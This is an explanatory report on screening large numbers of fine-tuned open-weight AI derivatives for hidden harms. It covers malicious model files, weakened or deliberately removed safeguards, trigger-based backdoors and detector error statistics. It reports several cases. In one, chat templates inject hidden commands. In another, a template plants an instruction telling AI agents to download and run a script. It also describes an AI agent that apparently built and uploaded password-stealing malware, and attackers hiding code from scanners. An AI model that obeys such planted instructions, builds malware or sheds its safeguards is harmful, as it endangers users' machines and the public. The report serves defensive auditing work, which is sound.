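# Statistical screening of large populations of fine-tuned AI models for hidden harms

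## What are fine-tuned derivatives, and what harms can they hide?

Statistical screening of fine-tuned AI models means running the same tests on many altered copies of AI models and using the results to decide which copies to examine more closely. It is needed because of how developers now distribute AI. A developer trains a large model at great cost and publishes its weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an answer. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls any model "open-weight" if the public can download its weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can change them and publish the result. The original is the base model, and any altered copy is a derivative.

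Most derivatives have a plain purpose, such as translating a particular language or running on a laptop. A few may have a hidden harm, meaning a dangerous property that the publisher does not disclose or that ordinary use does not reveal. An auditor, who might work for a website that hosts models, a company that uses them or a regulator, cannot study every derivative by hand.

### How people make derivatives

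Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data. A hospital might train a general language model on several thousand well-written discharge letters. Each training step shifts the weights slightly to make the example letters more probable. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, and the resulting model file is as large as the original.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) uses fewer computing resources than retraining all the weights, because it leaves the base weights alone and trains a small set of changes to add to them. Much of a language model consists of large tables of numbers. For a table W with d rows and k columns, LoRA learns two thin tables, B (d rows, r columns) and A (r rows, k columns), and the model computes with W + sBA, where s is a fixed scaling factor. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 16, W holds 16,777,216 numbers, while A and B together hold 131,072, less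 than 1 per cent as many. The publisher uploads only the thin tables, in a small file called a LoRA adapter, which does nothing until someone adds it to the right base model.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models of the same design, often with no further training. In the simplest merge, each new weight is a weighted average of the matching weights in two models, w times the first plus (1 − w) times the second. A fault in any of the parent models may pass into the merged model.

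Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks a model of seven billion weights from about 14 gigabytes to about 3.5. Four bits can represent only 16 levels, so the software rounds each weight to the nearest one. If the levels are 0.05 apart, for example, a weight of 0.237 becomes 0.25. People who quantise a model usually want its behaviour to stay the same, but rounding changes nearly every weight slightly, so a test result for the original may not hold for the compressed copy.

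Publishers often combine these steps. Hugging Face's *Models*, the live index of the largest public model hub, lists a popular image generator whose name ends in "Uncensored-Quantized". Someone removed the base model's restrictions and then compressed it.

### How many there are, and how they are related

The same index lists 3,192,960 models. The most detailed map of their ancestry is *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), which collected the metadata of all 1.86 million models on Hugging Face at the time and linked each derivative to the parent its publisher had named. In the resulting family trees, IBM's granite-3.1 had 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen were its direct children, five of them fine-tunes and the rest quantised copies, and only two of the eighteen had children of their own. Some other lineages run to nearly 40 generations.

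Across the whole hub, Laufer and colleagues found 191,072 logged links from a parent to a fine-tune. Their counts of family patterns imply that about 21 per cent of those fine-tunes (40,922) also had a logged grandparent and about 6 per cent (10,965) a logged great-grandparent, so most fine-tunes were made directly from a model that is not itself a logged fine-tune. Family sizes are very uneven. The data contain some 120 million pairs of siblings, or roughly 1,250 siblings for the average fine-tune, and a few enormous families must account for most of those pairs.

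A large family of derivatives gives an auditor many harmless relatives for comparison. Laufer and colleagues found that sibling fine-tunes resemble each other more than they resemble their parent in descriptive labels such as licence, language and task. This suggests that fine-tuning tends to push models in common directions, although the evidence is indirect because the study did not compare weights or behaviour. If so, an auditor who compared a derivative only with its base might mistake ordinary change for suspicious change. It would be better to compare it with a clean reference set, a group of derivatives believed harmless, preferably from the same base.

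The family trees also depend on what publishers choose to record. They leave out any model with no named parent, and a publisher with something to hide has a reason not to name one. About a third of all models lacked a model card, the page that describes a model's purpose and limits, and cards were missing most often among models with no recorded relatives. When a parent and its child both had cards, the child's was about half as long on average.

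Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, retrieved metadata for 834,963 Hugging Face models and identified 48,007 LoRA adapters among them. They looked for repositories with both a label for parameter-efficient fine-tuning (methods that train only a small number of weights) and the configuration file that such an adapter needs. They found 49,982 valid files, including those for LoRA, which was about 6 per cent of the models. Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family, was the most common base, with 13,421 adapters. The true number of adapters was probably higher, since the search missed any without the label or the file.

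Counts of a single model family's derivatives can differ by a factor of two or more, depending on how "derivative" is defined. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, or more than 200,000 if every model with a Qwen tag is included. In August the narrower count was 151,448 and growing by 180 to 210 a day, according to a passage from Hugging Face's summer report that Constellation Research reproduced. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 that same month, Rai (2026) reported in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. Hugging Face's narrower counts are consistent over time, which makes them the safer basis for an audit. A claim such as "one derivative in a thousand is harmful" means little unless the auditor specifies which list of derivatives it refers to.

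The population is also growing quickly, and most of it has few users. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese press account of the summer report, says that the number of public models rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, or about 2,500 a day, and that 85.6 per cent of models had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime. Hugging Face's spring report put that share at about half. Too few models were added in between to explain the difference, so the two reports probably counted differently, but on either figure more than a million models have almost no users who might notice and report a fault. Programs that identify themselves as AI agents now contribute to the growth too, and created about one in seven new repositories in September, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a news report on the hub's autumn figures.

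Derivatives nonetheless matter to ordinary users. In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), Longpre and colleagues found that 21 per cent of downloads went to supervised fine-tunes, 16 per cent to models with continued pretraining (further training on large amounts of general text) and 4 per cent to quantised copies. Models altered at least twice from their base accounted for 7 per cent.

### Variants that never appear on a hub

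A second population of fine-tuned models has no public index, and each company alone knows how many it hosts. Several AI companies let customers fine-tune a model without giving them its weights. The customer uploads training examples, the company runs the training on its own machines, and the customer receives a private name to use when sending requests to the new variant.

Hosting companies also serve open-weight models to people who do not want to run the models themselves. A host may quantise a model first to save memory, and users who request it by its original name may not know which version produces the answers. Outsiders can examine the hosted copy only through its replies, because the weights stay on the host's machines.

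What an auditor can test therefore depends on where the model sits and on who the auditor is.

| Model and auditor | Files and weights | Training data | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public fine-tune, merge or quantised copy; any auditor | Yes | Only if the publisher shares it | Yes, after loading the model |
| Public LoRA adapter; any auditor | Yes, for the adapter | Only if the publisher shares it | Yes, with the right base model |
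| Customer's fine-tune; the provider's own auditor | Yes | Yes, unless privacy terms forbid it | Yes |
| Customer's fine-tune; outside auditor | No | No | Only with the customer's or provider's permission |
| Compressed copy behind an interface; outside auditor | No | No | Yes |

The provider's auditor can see the most, including the training examples, which are often unavailable for public models. Hugging Face does not enforce a standard form for model cards, as Taraghi and colleagues note, so the field that names the training data may be empty or wrong. A provider can also withdraw a harmful variant from everyone at once. Casper and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably recall an open-weight model once others have copied it, which is a reason to test public derivatives early.

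### Four kinds of harm

**Malicious code in the model file.** Some file formats can store instructions as well as numbers. The best known is pickle, a general-purpose format for the programming language Python. A computer may run a pickle file's instructions as soon as someone opens the file.

*Example: A student downloads a model that summarises articles. While the model loads, a hidden instruction copies the student's saved passwords to a stranger's server. The summaries are excellent.*

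Questioning this model would not expose the harm, which is done before the model generates any text. The suitable test is to scan its file without running it. Such scans take little enough compute to cover an entire hub, and one in November 2026 covered all public repositories.

**Weakened safeguards.** Developers usually train a model to refuse certain requests, such as instructions for making a weapon. Fine-tuning can undo that training even when nobody intends it to. Taraghi and colleagues fine-tuned four model families on harmless conversations and tested 235 variants in eleven categories of hazard. The safety of Google's Gemma fell the most, while Meta's Llama stayed comparatively stable and Qwen improved modestly. LoRA generally weakened safety less than methods that train an invisible prefix to the user's prompt.

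*Example: A company fine-tunes a model on polite, helpful customer emails. Afterwards the model answers dangerous questions that its base would have refused. Nobody at the company thought to ask any.*

Some developers remove safeguards deliberately, and often say so. Casper and colleagues report thousands of text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards. Four of the thirty trending models on Hugging Face's index have "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names. "Abliterated" means that someone has edited out the part of the model's internal activity associated with refusing. These models may be dangerous, but their names disclose the missing safeguards. Users lose that warning when somebody uploads the same weights under an innocent name or merges them into another model without mentioning it.

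To test for weakened safeguards, an auditor sends the derivative a fixed set of harmful requests and compares its refusal rate with those of the base model and harmless relatives. The comparison matters because some base models have fewer safeguards than others. The Mistral model in the study came with a notice that it "does not have any moderation mechanism", so one of its derivatives may comply with harmful requests even if fine-tuning removed no safeguards. The auditor should also score each hazard category separately, since Taraghi and colleagues found that an overall score can hide a sharp decline in one category.

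A backdoor is harmful behaviour that someone trains into a model to appear only when a particular input, the trigger, is present.

*Example: A coding assistant writes sound programs for everyone. When a request mentions one particular bank's software library, the assistant inserts a flaw that lets an intruder in.*

Casper and colleagues observe that when many people handle a model, any of them could introduce a backdoor. Asking the model more questions is a poor way to detect one, because the model may answer just as a harmless model would unless a question contains the trigger. Without the trigger, an auditor learns little more from ten thousand answers than from ten. Nor can the auditor try every possible trigger, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word sequences alone. Detection has to rely on other methods, such as looking for traces in the weights or searching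 for likely triggers.

Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Adapters suit this use because they are small and easy to share. Image models also make up a large part of the population of fine-tuned models. In Laufer and colleagues' data, the model with the most direct derivatives was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator.

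*Example: A publisher trains an adapter on abuse images and uploads it as a "portrait style", with a few innocent pictures on its page.*

Most auditors cannot test the adapter by generating images and looking at them, because making such images is a crime in many countries. They have to work from the adapter's weights, its description and any training data they can lawfully examine.

### Harmless or harmful: the basic statistics

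Each test compares the hypothesis that a model is harmless in a particular respect with the hypothesis that it is harmful in that respect. The evidence is a suspicion score from a detector, which is any procedure that scores a model by examining its files, weights or answers. Scores vary among harmless models, so a harmless model may get a high score by chance.

A model's p-value is the proportion of harmless models that would score at least as high as it did. If 3 per cent would, its p-value is 0.03. People often misread this as a 3 per cent probability that the model is harmless.

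Suppose 10 of the 100 are harmful and 90 are harmless. The auditor flags as suspicious every model with a p-value of 0.10 or less. Ten per cent of the harmless models will meet that condition by chance, which makes 9 false alarms. Suppose 8 of the 10 harmful models also meet it.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

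Four terms describe this result:

- Prevalence is the share of all models that are harmful: 10 of 100, or 10 per cent.
- Sensitivity is the share of harmful models that the detector flags: 8 of 10, or 80 per cent.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless models that the detector flags: 9 of 90, or 10 per cent.
- Precision is the share of flagged models that are harmful: 8 of 17, or about 47 per cent.

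Every flagged model had a p-value of 0.10 or less, yet more than half of them are harmless. The reason is that harmless models outnumber harmful ones nine to one, so even a small share of them makes a long list. With prevalence π, sensitivity S and false positive rate F, the general formula is

precision = πS / (πS + (1 − π)F).

S and F depend on the detector and its threshold, but π depends on the population of models. The same detector's precision will therefore differ between hubs, and will be much lower where fewer than one in ten models are harmful.

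Sensitivity can also mislead, because it can average over harms that have little in common. Suppose that 8 of the 10 harmful models had weakened safeguards and the other 2 had backdoors. A detector that sends plain harmful requests might flag all 8 models with weakened safeguards but miss the 2 with backdoors, which would then be among the 83 that passed. Its overall sensitivity would still be 80 per cent, even though its sensitivity to backdoors was zero.

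## What do model hubs and fine-tuning services check today?

Hugging Face scans uploaded files for malicious code, but it documents no checks that involve running a model and examining its answers. Fine-tuning services receive training examples from customers instead of model files, so they screen the examples, and at least two services also test the finished model by prompting it. An auditor of public models can therefore build on existing results about malicious code, but will find almost nothing about weakened safeguards or backdoors.

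### The path of an uploaded file

Hugging Face records the upload of a derivative, and every later edit, as a commit. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, each commit triggers a malware scan of every file, which can take a few minutes. Each file then gets an "ok" or "infected" badge. A single unsafe file puts a warning on the repository, and Hugging Face advises the owner to delete that file. If a file has neither badge, its scan may be unfinished or may have failed.

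Hugging Face also checks pickle files with an open-source tool called PickleScan. Some of a pickle file's instructions rebuild the model by importing Python functions and calling them. PickleScan reads the instructions without running them and compares the imported functions with lists of safe and dangerous ones (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026, *DITTO*). On a flagged file's page, Hugging Face shows an "Unsafe" badge and the names of the imports, such as a function that sends commands to the operating system.

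Three security companies scan the files too, and Hugging Face displays their findings alongside its own. Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, has covered public repositories since October 2024. It looks for dangerous code in pickle files, files made with the Keras toolkit and several other formats, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on Protect AI. Guardian also opens archives inside other archives, where attackers sometimes hide code.

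Hugging Face added JFrog's scanner in March 2025. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog, the scanner is meant to reduce false alarms by extracting any code it finds and analysing what that code would do. VirusTotal (2025), which collects verdicts from many antivirus programs, announced an integration with Hugging Face in October 2025.

| Check | What it inspects | What a user sees |
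|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's malware scan | Every file, at each commit | A badge on the file and a warning if any file is unsafe |
| PickleScan | The functions that a pickle file imports | A list of the imports and a safety label |
| Protect AI's Guardian | Files in public repositories, for any means of running code | An alert on the model's page and a link to a report |
| JFrog's scanner | Code in model and configuration files, for malicious use | A verdict with an explanation, even for a dismissed warning |
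| VirusTotal | Model files, datasets and related files | A verdict and a link to the public report |

All five tools read a model's files without running the model. Protect AI and JFrog look for one kind of backdoor, which they call architectural. A model's architecture is the sequence of calculations it performs, and an attacker can add a branch that gives a fixed answer to a chosen input. A scanner can find this branch by reading the file. Fine-tuning can produce the same behaviour by changing only the weights, in which case the file contains only ordinary-looking numbers. Detecting that kind of backdoor requires analysing the model's weights or answers.

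*Example: A publisher fine-tunes a medical chatbot to recommend one company's drug whenever a question mentions a particular symptom. The upload contains no code, so every file scanner passes it. The scanners have made no mistake, because none of them checks medical advice.*

### How many of the warnings are false?

Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that Guardian had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories by 1 April 2025. It had found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, or nearly seven per affected model. If each of those models had its own repository, Guardian had flagged about 3.7 per cent of the repositories.

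A month earlier, JFrog (2025) had analysed every Hugging Face model with an "unsafe" label from pickle scanning. It judged more than 96 per cent of the labels false, so a reviewer would have had to check at least 24 harmless models for each harmful one. JFrog traced many of the false alarms to a single Python function that looks up part of an object by name. Attackers can use it to reach a dangerous command, but many image-recognition models use it to find one of their own functions. JFrog also counted more than 28,000 models with the milder label "suspicious", including a legitimate model with three million downloads a month. It warned that so many labels would lead users to ignore them.

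Protect AI and JFrog define "unsafe" differently. Protect AI treats any ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe, whatever the code is for, because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. JFrog tries to establish whether the code would do harm.

*Example: A model file prints the date each time someone opens it. Under Protect AI's definition the file is unsafe, because it runs code. Under JFrog's definition it is harmless.*

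An auditor has to choose a definition of a harmful model before calculating any error rate, because prevalence, sensitivity and precision all depend on it. A company that never needs code in its model files can adopt Protect AI's definition and reject every file that contains code. An auditor who has to review each flag by hand, or accuse a publisher of wrongdoing, needs a definition closer to JFrog's.

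Both companies sell scanners, and their figures come from their own marketing. JFrog published the 96 per cent figure when it launched its product, and decided for itself which flags were false. It also documented a model that was labelled "safe" even though it fetched a second, malicious model as soon as a user loaded it. Outsiders can check that missed threat more easily than the 96 per cent figure.

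Qin and colleagues, who work at four universities, independently studied the Hub's labels on 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found 9,544 pickle-based model files. Hugging Face had labelled 5,840 of these "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe", so about a third of the 8,859 files with a valid scan result carried a warning. The other 685 files, or 7 per cent, had no valid result.

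Qin and colleagues classed all 21 "unsafe" files as harmless. That fits JFrog's finding, although popular models are probably less likely than obscure ones to be malicious. They then ran PickleScan on those 21 files and the 685 without a result. It flagged 177 of the 706 (25 per cent), although all 706 were harmless. The false-positive rate for pickle files in general may well be lower, since this group excluded every file that Hugging Face had already labelled "safe".

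Their own scanner, DITTO, reduces false alarms by looking at how a file uses each function as well as which functions it imports. It simulates the pickle instructions without executing the dangerous ones, records the steps that matter for security and checks whether they make sense as part of rebuilding a model. On a benchmark of 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, DITTO caught every malicious file and flagged 0.7 per cent of the harmless ones. At that rate it would raise about 67 false alarms on the 9,544 popular files, compared with the 3,019 warnings from Hugging Face's labels.

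These results call for some caution because the same team built the scanner and the benchmark. Even if the 92 malicious files were a random sample of real attacks, zero misses would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 3 per cent. Attackers also choose their methods to evade scanners. None of the three existing scanners could complete a scan of one group of malicious files in the study, because the attacker had packaged the code where the loading software would find it but the scanners would not.

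*Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about scanners that fail to finish. The researchers, at eBay, built 145 families of test files, where a family is one file plus any renamed copies, and ran three open-source scanners on them. Seventy families were malicious, 65 were harmless, and the other ten contained damaged files with no correct answer.

| Scanner | Families with a verdict (of 135) | Malicious families flagged (of 70) | Harmless families flagged (of 65) |
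|---|---|---|---|
| ModelAudit | 135 | 70 | 60 |
| Fickling | 110 | 60 | 50 |
| ModelScan | 67 | 22 | 0 |

ModelScan had 100 per cent precision and sensitivity on the families it classified, but it reached no verdict on 48 of the 70 malicious families. If a hub treated unfinished scans as passes, ModelScan's sensitivity would fall to 22 out of 70, or 31 per cent. ModelAudit and Fickling detected all 48 of those families, which is a reason to send unfinished scans to a second tool.

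Combining scanners did not reduce false alarms. When Lan and colleagues flagged a family if any of the three scanners did, they flagged 60 of the 65 harmless families, as many as ModelAudit alone. Most of these contained unusual but harmless code, so the warnings would count as correct under Protect AI's definition. The researchers also made all the files themselves and chose many of the harmless ones to test how scanners handle such code. A hub would see a much lower false positive rate if most of its files contained no such code.

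Speed also matters when an auditor has millions of files to scan. The median scan took 0.06 seconds with Fickling, 0.96 seconds with ModelAudit and 14.3 seconds with ModelScan. Scanning one file from each of 3.27 million repositories in a single process would therefore take about two and a half days with Fickling, five weeks with ModelAudit or a year and a half with ModelScan. These times will vary by computer, and an auditor can divide the work among many machines.

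### The Malspark scan of November 2026

The most complete search of the hub so far looked for malicious code outside pickle files. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026, done for a security project called Malspark. Of these, 226,310 contained models in GGUF, a format people often use to run models on their own computers. The GGUF repositories held 2.56 petabytes of weights, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026). The scan found five malicious models from two accounts, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total by 27 November.

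Many people regard the GGUF format as safer than pickle because opening a GGUF file does not run code in the way that opening a pickle file can. A GGUF file holds the model's weights and usually a chat template, a small program that arranges a conversation into the text the model reads. Both attackers used the template, which can add instructions that the user never sees.

The first account uploaded two models on 22 and 24 November. Each file had a Windows program attached after the end of the weights, in a part of the file that the software for running GGUF models never reads. The templates were still harmless, and the models answered normally. On 26 November the account replaced the templates, after which the models began every answer with a command that would start the hidden program if the user ran it. The program could steal passwords and monitor the user's screen.

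The second account published three identical copies of a small Qwen model. When a user's message contained a common phrase, the template added a false instruction for any AI agent using the model to download and run a script. This would work only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so nobody has reported what it did.

Antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live files, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). The Malspark tool detected them because it examined 572,184 templates and any data left over after the weights, all without running a model.

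KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) confirmed that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. An independent check on 28 November put the downloads at 2,807. Nobody knows how many computers the attacks infected, and the download count doesn't measure this, since one person may download a model several times and never run it.

A scan result applies only to the version scanned. An auditor who read the first account's templates on 25 November would have found nothing wrong, but the result would have been out of date a day later. Auditors should record the exact commit and a hash (a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if the file does), and test again after every change.

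Frequent scans did not help Hugging Face in this case. By its own account, the new templates should have triggered new scans on 26 November, but its scanners did not recognise this kind of attack. File size may also have been an obstacle. KIberblick reports that Hugging Face's documentation limits the malware scan to files under 2 gigabytes, although according to a copy of the documentation from July, every file is scanned. If the limit applies, a typical seven-billion-weight model is too large to scan even when compressed to 4 bits per weight.

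Hashes also let an auditor follow a model across websites. On 29 November, one of the malicious files was still available from Ollama, another service that distributes models, where it had 173 downloads. KIberblick identified the file without downloading it, by comparing its hash with the one Düzgün had published.

In the second account's models, a trigger set off the harmful behaviour, as in a backdoor, but the behaviour came from the template and not from the weights. An auditor would have missed it by loading the weights with a standard template or by comparing them with those of other Qwen models. Behaviour tests should therefore run each model with all the files its publisher supplied.

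The figure of five in 3.27 million does not cover every kind of harmful model, because the scan looked for particular hiding places and could not detect weakened safeguards or harmful training. It also leaves out any malicious model that Hugging Face had removed before the scan.

### An uploader who came back

One such removal had happened two days earlier. On 24 November, JFrog described a new account that had published a fake fine-tune of a Llama model, whose files contained a program for stealing passwords and access keys. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarised the case. JFrog concluded that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the model. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's own machine and sent the agent's keys to Hugging Face, where JFrog found them.

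About five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second malicious model. It had no weights, and the harmful code was in an ordinary Python script that would run only if the user had allowed the model to run its own code. A pickle scanner had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

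The account kept its identification number when its name changed, so a hub that linked its warnings to that number could have examined the second upload more closely because of the first. A detector that works only on weights would have had nothing to score. An auditor should therefore review a "model" without weights rather than pass it.

An earlier attack, in May, also relied on an accompanying script. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes how someone copied the page of a real OpenAI model almost word for word and added a script that installed password-stealing software. The repository reached the top of the trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, according to The Hacker News (2026). The attacker may have inflated that number to make the model look trustworthy. Further investigation uncovered six more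 repositories with a similar script.

### Moderation of models without safeguards

Hugging Face's content policy covers some of the harms that its scanners cannot detect. It prohibits models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported in November that the policy is less clear about models that have merely lost their safeguards. In July, the hub held more than 6,500 models labelled as having no safeguards, and many were still there in November.

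Hugging Face has removed such models unevenly. In early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, that its publisher had advertised as "abliterated for offensive cyber". The same publisher's other GLM-5.3 derivative stayed up, although its page gives a refusal rate of only 7.5 per cent for harmful requests. Another publisher's derivative, advertised as "built for offensive cybersecurity", was also still available, and its makers say they have tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and not the others.

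The inconsistency reflects a disagreement about how much risk these models create. Developers of tools for removing safeguards point out that people will not necessarily use the resulting models to do harm. One of them, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, says that the process "turns a model into an answering machine" and does nothing more. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but thinks that giving everyone models with the safeguards already removed creates an obvious extra risk. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped to establish the technique, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn".

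The policy is hard to audit because it depends on what a model was "designed" for, and the main evidence of that is the publisher's description. A publisher can delete the word "offensive" from a model's name without changing its weights. An auditor who measures how often each derivative complies with harmful requests would treat identical models alike, whatever their names, but moderators would still have to decide what level of compliance justifies removal.

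The chip maker Nvidia has announced that it is buying Hugging Face, which would make it responsible for that decision. Stokel-Walker argues that the purchase makes the unclear policy more of a problem.

### What fine-tuning services check

A company that fine-tunes its own models for customers has more control than a hub, because it trains each variant itself and decides whether to release it. OpenAI has screened customers' training data with its standard moderation tool and a second system based on GPT-4 since it opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023. By 2025 its developer documentation also described a test of the finished model in 13 categories of harm. OpenAI set a pass mark for each category, blocked the model if too many of its answers failed, and let the customer see which categories it had failed.

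Microsoft described a similar procedure for the OpenAI models on its Azure cloud service. Before training, software checked the customer's examples for violent, sexual, hateful and self-harm content. The training job failed if any of this content exceeded a set severity. After training, the software held simulated conversations with the new model, and Microsoft refused to deploy the model if too many replies were harmful.

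*Example: A games company fine-tunes a model on dialogue for a murder mystery. The data check stops the job because several scenes are violent. The company removes them and tries again, and this time the simulated conversations decide whether it can use the model.*

The second check matters because clean data can still produce an unsafe model. Taraghi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless conversations weakened the safeguards of some models. Checking examples one at a time may also miss a harmful pattern that appears only across many of them.

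The more categories a provider tests the finished model in, the more likely a harmless model is to fail one by chance. If a harmless model has a 1 per cent chance of failing each of the 13 categories, and the categories are independent, its chance of failing at least one is 1 − 0.99¹³, or about 12 per cent. To block only 1 per cent of harmless models, a provider would need a much more lenient pass mark in each category, and would then miss more of the harmful models. Neither company's documentation gave the error rates an outsider would need to judge this trade-off.

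Microsoft also stated that it kept only the final decision on whether a customer could deploy the model. That protects the customer's privacy, but it discards information that screening depends on, because a model that barely passed has the same record as one that passed easily. A provider that kept the scores could build a clean reference set and notice when a passing model's result was unusual for its family. A backdoor could still go unnoticed, because simulated conversations are unlikely to contain the trigger.

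## How rare are harmful derivatives, and what does rarity do to an alarm?

No reliable figure exists for the share of derivatives that are harmful. Existing counts suggest that a few models in ten thousand have suspicious code and a few in a thousand openly advertise missing safeguards. Accidental weakening of safeguards is probably much more common, and nobody has a credible estimate for backdoors. An auditor needs at least a rough figure, because the rarer a harm is, the larger the share of flags that will be false.

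Only a random sample can estimate prevalence directly. The auditor draws models at random from a defined list, with equal probability, and tests every one drawn. Most researchers have instead searched for words that suggest harm or picked popular models.

*Example: An auditor searches a hub of 100,000 models for the word "uncensored", tests the 300 results and finds that 240 comply with harmful requests. Prevalence is not 80 per cent, because the auditor chose models that were likely to comply. It is not 0.24 per cent either, because nobody has tested the other 99,700.*

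### Openly weakened safeguards

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched the names, tags and model cards of text-generating models on Hugging Face up to 9 September 2025. The 18 search terms included "uncensored", "jailbreak" and "roleplay", though "roleplay" could equally describe an ordinary storytelling model. The search found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts, roughly 0.4 per cent of the more than two million models then on Hugging Face.

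Sokhansanj tested 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe requests. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0 per cent of the requests and the unmodified models with 19.2 per cent. A script chose the 20 by taking the top-ranked model from each base family, favouring large and recent models that appeared to be modified. Some of the requests were unsafe only under one country's rules, such as a request for a poem praising Tibetan independence. For both reasons, the first figure does not mean that 80 per cent of the 8,608 models lack safeguards.

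Stokel-Walker reported that, in July 2026, at least 6,500 models on the hub carried the label "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" (the name of a tool for removing refusals). They made up about 0.2 per cent of the hub's nearly three million models. The 2025 search used many more terms, so the share may not have halved in ten months. Both percentages count image and speech models in the total, so the share among text models must be higher.

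A label is weak evidence of how a model behaves. In *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, Hurtado (2026) checked 71 public models labelled as having no safeguards and found that 14 still refused harmful requests. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) tested public derivatives of a small Llama model. The one named "Abliterated" scored about 2 points below Meta's official chat model on safety, while one made for programming scored about 3 points below.

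Prevalence also depends on whether the auditor counts repositories or downloads. One account that converts models into other formats hosts 1,593 of the repositories in Sokhansanj's data, and five accounts received 61 per cent of the downloads. A few removals could therefore cut downloads sharply while barely changing the share of repositories.

These counts cover only models labeled as lacking safeguards. A keyword search cannot find unlabeled models that have lost their safeguards, and the number of those could be smaller or much larger.

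### Safeguards weakened by accident

Weakened safeguards may not be a rare harm, because fine-tuning on harmless data often causes them. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on five ordinary datasets, producing 138 variants. They classed a variant as weakened if its compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points, and 84 of the 138 (61 per cent) met that threshold.

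Whether a variant weakened depended mostly on its training data. The researchers made 105 of the variants by training LoRA adapters for seven of the models. Of the 63 trained on general or programming instructions, 54 weakened (86 per cent), compared with 3 of the 42 trained on mathematics problems or medical questions (7 per cent).

If those rates held on a hub where half the fine-tunes used instruction data, about 46 per cent of all fine-tunes there would have weakened safeguards. If only a fifth did, about 23 per cent would. Nobody knows the real mix. The 61 per cent reflects the researchers' choice of datasets and training methods, so it is not an estimate for any hub.

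Which variants count as "weakened" also depends on the definition. One Ministral variant complied with 28 per cent of harmful requests but did not count as weakened, because the original already complied with 24 per cent. A Qwen variant at 13 per cent did count, because its original complied with only 2 per cent. A fixed limit of 20 per cent would reverse both classifications.

Two derivatives can also differ by chance. Cao and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset three times, changing only the random seed, a number that controls the random choices in training. The three compliance rates typically differed by 5 points and in one case by 26. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) also measured variation among five similarly tuned copies. An auditor therefore cannot assume a derivative is safe just because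 another with the same recipe passed.

Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, found that the language of the fine-tuning data makes a large difference to a model's safety. They tested 357 models, nearly all made by fine-tuning one of six small chat models on the same thousand harmless examples in one of nine languages. A Gemma model with one billion weights complied with 30.2 per cent of harmful English requests before fine-tuning and 76.8 per cent after training on Hindi examples. The smallest Qwen model's compliance fell from 83.2 to 36.5 per cent after the same training. This drop may be a sign of damage, because fine-tuning also made the model less willing to answer harmless requests.

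Testing only in English can hide the problem. After training on Portuguese examples, a larger Gemma model complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. It generally complied with fewer harmful requests in English after training in other languages.

Three of the same researchers had tested popular community fine-tunes for toxic language in 2024. They chose two heavily downloaded derivatives of each chat model, and noticed that the most popular ones were often multilingual or uncensored. Because they chose models that many people were using, they could not estimate how common toxic derivatives were on the hub. Hawkins and colleagues cite the study among several that found very inconsistent safety results after fine-tuning.

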